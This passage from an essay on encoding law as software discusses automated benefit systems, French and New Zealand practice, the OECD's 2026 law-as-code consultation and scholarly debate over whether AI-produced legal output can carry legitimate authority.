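Most countries use the first arrangement, in which courts act as the correctors. Diver's chapter in COHUBICOL's research, *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, defends the underlying principle that only a court can declare with authority what a statute means. Under this principle, an agency's program is one interpretation among others, and a judge owes it no deference.

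But people affected by the program rarely know this. Diver points out that they may take its output as binding, and the design of the software gives them little reason to question it. Programmers also have to turn a ruling back into code. After the Court of Appeal ruled in Danielle Johnson's favour in 2020, for example, the government had to work out how to change the Universal Credit calculation. Diver worries about an "infinite regress", in which judges write text, programmers interpret it, and judges then have to review the new program. The regress seems less serious than the delay it causes, because human officials have always had to interpret the judgments against them, and each ruling usually leaves less to argue about.

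A 2016 French law lets people request an agency's source code, with exceptions for matters such as security. It also requires most agencies to publish the main rules of the algorithms they use for individual decisions.

Publishing code helps only if somebody can read it. Merigoux and colleagues found the bug in French family-benefit software because the relevant file was public, only 365 lines long, and written in Python, a common language, but nobody could have checked Cristal in the same way.

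The agency also has to publish the right version. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights group, is one of several organisations in a legal dispute with CNAF over a different algorithm, a statistical one that selects recipients for checks. CNAF switched to a new version in January 2026 and published it, but the disputed decision was made while the old version was in use. The group requested the old version on 28 January and had received no answer when it filed its next arguments, so the claimants still could not see which variables the old version used. A few weeks without an answer isn't a refusal, but the case shows why an agency should publish every version that has affected people and keep them all available.

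Open code can also lead to disputes about who speaks for the government. In 2014, a French government incubator launched Mes Aides, an open-source website that estimated which benefits a person could get. According to the Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022), the government folded the site into a broader platform in 2020 after internal disputes over authority. People could easily mistake an estimate on a government website for an official answer.

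**Writing text and code together.** In early 2018 New Zealand put legislative drafters, policy analysts, service designers and a software developer in one team for three weeks. The Service Innovation Lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* describes the process they were trying to fix, in which drafters write a law, analysts and lawyers in each agency turn it into business rules, and developers turn those rules into code. Each group works without full knowledge of the previous step, and the analysts and lawyers answer only to their own organisation.

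The team concluded that rules are hard to encode unless their drafters planned for it, and that some laws are unsuitable for encoding. It tested the approach in two brief experiments on existing legislation and acknowledged that it had explored its ideas in fairly little depth. The country's accident compensation agency later tried the approach and found it valuable, according to the Service Innovation Lab's *Legislation as Code*. Both assessments come from participants, so they are better evidence that officials like working this way than that it produces more accurate programs.

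Denmark has gone further by changing how ministries write the law itself. Since 2018, they have had to make new legislation "digital-ready" by preferring simple rules and unambiguous terms, so that computers can process more cases with less human discretion. The same approach could hurt some CalFresh applicants. CalFresh counts the income a household "reasonably anticipates". A digital-ready version might instead count last month's pay, which a computer could do without a caseworker. But a person living alone who earned $2,600 last month and has just lost their job would then be over both income limits and get nothing.

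Diver fears that under such pressure, policies that are hard to encode will never reach the legislature. The concern is fair, but French ministries already rewrite rules out of public view to suit CNAF's software. If a legislature openly chose last month's pay, voters would at least know who was responsible.

**Enacting the code.** The legal scholar Andrew Le Sueur, whom Diver quotes, makes the best argument for having a legislature adopt the program itself. He argues that the program in an automated system governs the relationship between citizen and state, so it should be under democratic control like other legislation.

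Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes oppose enacting code as law, warning that it would undermine the role of judges and give the executive too much power. The New Zealand Law Foundation summarises their report in *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021). Diver explains that if a case fell into a gap in the code, a judge would have to either write new code or give a ruling in words, which officials would then translate into code. The New Zealand report still favours encoding law. It recommends redrafting the country's main planning law with the help of code, as long as the code remains subordinate to the written text.

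Legislatures enact small pieces of mathematics, such as the formulas that set tax rates in Germany's Income Tax Act. But no national legislature seems to have made an entire program the binding text of a statute. A practical reason for caution is that few members of any parliament could follow 7,000 lines of code, so their vote would add little real control.

### The OECD's consultation and the Stanford pilot

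The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a consultation in July 2026 on what it calls "law as code". Under this model, the state would authorise a machine-executable version of the law in force and share it with agencies, courts, businesses and AI systems. Each part would link to the legal text it came from, which would remain binding. Terms that need judgment would stay identifiable rather than being converted into fixed rules without notice.

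Today each agency and supplier translates the same law into code separately, and the OECD expects a shared version to save work and make results more consistent. It also argues that governments need to keep control of the legal logic as AI systems take on more official tasks. The OECD's *Law as Code* (2025) describes a related Austrian project as groundwork for implementing laws with logic programming. According to an OECD database entry, officials would ideally produce the formal version during law-making, so that it captures what the text was meant to do.

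The consultation states that law as code does not affect how the law is interpreted, which may be true in court but is doubtful in a welfare office. When the state's own encoding produces a refusal, a caseworker has little reason to check the statute. A shared encoding would also spread any mistake to every system that used it. Separate encodings at least reveal disputed points when they differ, as the model-written versions of the EU's AI Act did. A government could keep that advantage by commissioning two independent encodings, comparing them, and publishing the reason for each choice before authorising one.

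*Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Code has about 33 million words and, like other legal codes, contains obsolete or unlawful provisions that nobody has removed. An encoder has to decide which provisions to include, because including an obsolete or unlawful one can produce wrong answers, and omitting one that is still in force amounts to repealing it without a vote.

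A Stanford University group used an AI search tool to help San Francisco's City Attorney find outdated reporting requirements. The resulting ordinance was more than 350 pages long and eliminated about a third of the city's reporting requirements. The software only suggested requirements to review, and the city changed its law by the usual means, which is a sensible division of labour. AI tools do make mistakes at this task. At the US housing department, an employee reported that one had wrongly flagged regulatory language as going beyond the statute.

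For Congress, Ho and colleagues propose "Sludge Units", which would prepare large packages of revisions for a quick yes-or-no vote without amendments. Their supporting measures include public participation, open machine-readable law and a pilot of computable statutes, which a computer can execute. The ban on amendments would stop members from changing a package item by item, but anyone who objected to a single item would have to accept it or reject the whole package. That may be tolerable for repealing forgotten reporting duties, but it would be a poor way to approve an encoding, where the disputed choice might be one line among thousands.

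### Would perfect reasoning be enough?

Some legal scholars doubt that a machine's output could have the authority of law, even if the machine interpreted every law correctly.

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, borrows the distinction between "easy" and "hard" problems from the philosophy of mind. Accuracy, bias and transparency are "easy" problems in that people can at least imagine what a solution would look like. The "hard" problem, which Avery leaves open, is whether law that AI produces or substantially shapes can be as legitimate as law made by people. Patients don't mind whether a surgeon or a robot removes a tumour if the operation goes well, but the authority of law may depend on people having deliberated about it and made moral judgments in the first person. Avery also cites evidence that people see law as less authoritative when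 a machine wrote it.

The most convincing reply is that authority comes from adopting a text, not from writing it. Civil servants and lobbyists draft many of the bills that legislators pass, but the vote makes them law. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, once asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the answer in his judgment. He said he could take responsibility for the paragraph because he already knew what it should say. The survey evidence is also less troubling than it looks, because it measures how people feel about a new technology, and those feelings may change.

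But adoption has to involve some deliberation, which is missing when a judge signs a paragraph without checking it or a legislature passes a program nobody has read. The reply also works better for applying rules than for making them. When a program compares $2,678.41 with a limit of $2,082, its authority comes from the law that set the limit. But a model that decides whether a county's doubts about someone's income are "reasonable" is filling a gap that the legislature left for a person to fill.

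### Is a machine that writes judgments judging?

A related objection is that AI can't do a judge's job, however good its text becomes. On this view, judging means hearing people, understanding their situation and deciding for reasons, and a model only produces text that resembles a judgment. McBride argues in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* that neither a correct answer nor a series of reasoning steps is evidence of legal reasoning. She writes that a model matches patterns in text without reflecting on justice or fundamental rights. If people treat its output as law, they will start to accept statistics in place of interpretation.

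Some of McBride's evidence is out of date. She mentions that GPT-4 scored lower on the essay part of the bar exam and that machine-learning systems reason poorly by analogy. Newer models are far more capable, and GPT-5 did better than federal judges at working out which state's law applied to a car accident. Better scores can't refute her main claim, though, because it doesn't depend on them.

The objection, like the worry about unfaithful reasons, matters less when the law allows only one result. Most benefit claims never reach a judge, so the realistic alternative to the software is a busy caseworker using a staff guide that may contain errors. The objection is much stronger when someone must choose between defensible readings. A judge who decides that a ban on vehicles covers scooters affects every scooter owner, and has to defend that decision under their own name. An official could take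 on that responsibility for a model's draft, but only by actually considering the other readings.

### Room to argue

Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch legal theorist who has led much of the work on this subject, accepts that law can run on computers. In *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI*, Hildebrandt (2021) argues that legal judgment is not computable, that people can nevertheless make it computable in different ways, and that the choice between those ways matters. The French housing forms are an example, since other programmers could have asked different questions.

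She also worries that code fixes today's reading of the law for cases nobody has seen yet, which is where the title *Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past* comes from. The Universal Credit claimants could at least argue for a flexible reading of "based on", and persuade a lower court, because the rule was written in words, but the program had no way to take that argument into account.

Diver adds that people can object to a written rule in the time between reading it and applying it. Code applies the rule at once, so the people who write the rule also decide what it means and whether there will be any way out. The poor are likely to suffer most, because others can pay a lawyer to look beyond the standard answer.

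Some writers would welcome faster and more certain law. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) reports that *The Legal Singularity* (2023), by Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie, proposes reorganising law around computational rules and real-time prediction. Markou disputes that this would perfect the legal order. It is valuable for people to know in advance how the law applies to them, but the man in San Diego could have had a certain answer about his unemployment benefit and still have wanted somebody to hear why he thought it was wrong.

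The strongest defence of code is that human officials also apply readings that nobody outside the office has seen. The New Zealand team reported that some government rules are not publicly available. Robodebt's averaging came from a department's instructions, and a Californian caseworker may be relying on a county guide with the wrong date. People usually learn of such readings only after a refusal. If an agency published a readable program before using it, people could have more opportunity to contest a rule than they have now. A campaign group, for example, could run the program on thousands of invented households and object before anyone lost money.

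This defence depends on publication, and it doesn't account for caseworkers' ability to bend a rule when it produces an absurd result. The Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity whose research Diver describes, found that Universal Credit's software departed from the legislation in places and left staff no room for workarounds, such as accepting a claim early when fairness required it. To preserve that room, an agency could send people its proposed calculation before the decision takes effect and give an official the power to change it. The South African woman with the R700 deposit would then have had a chance to explain that the money was for her mother's medicine.
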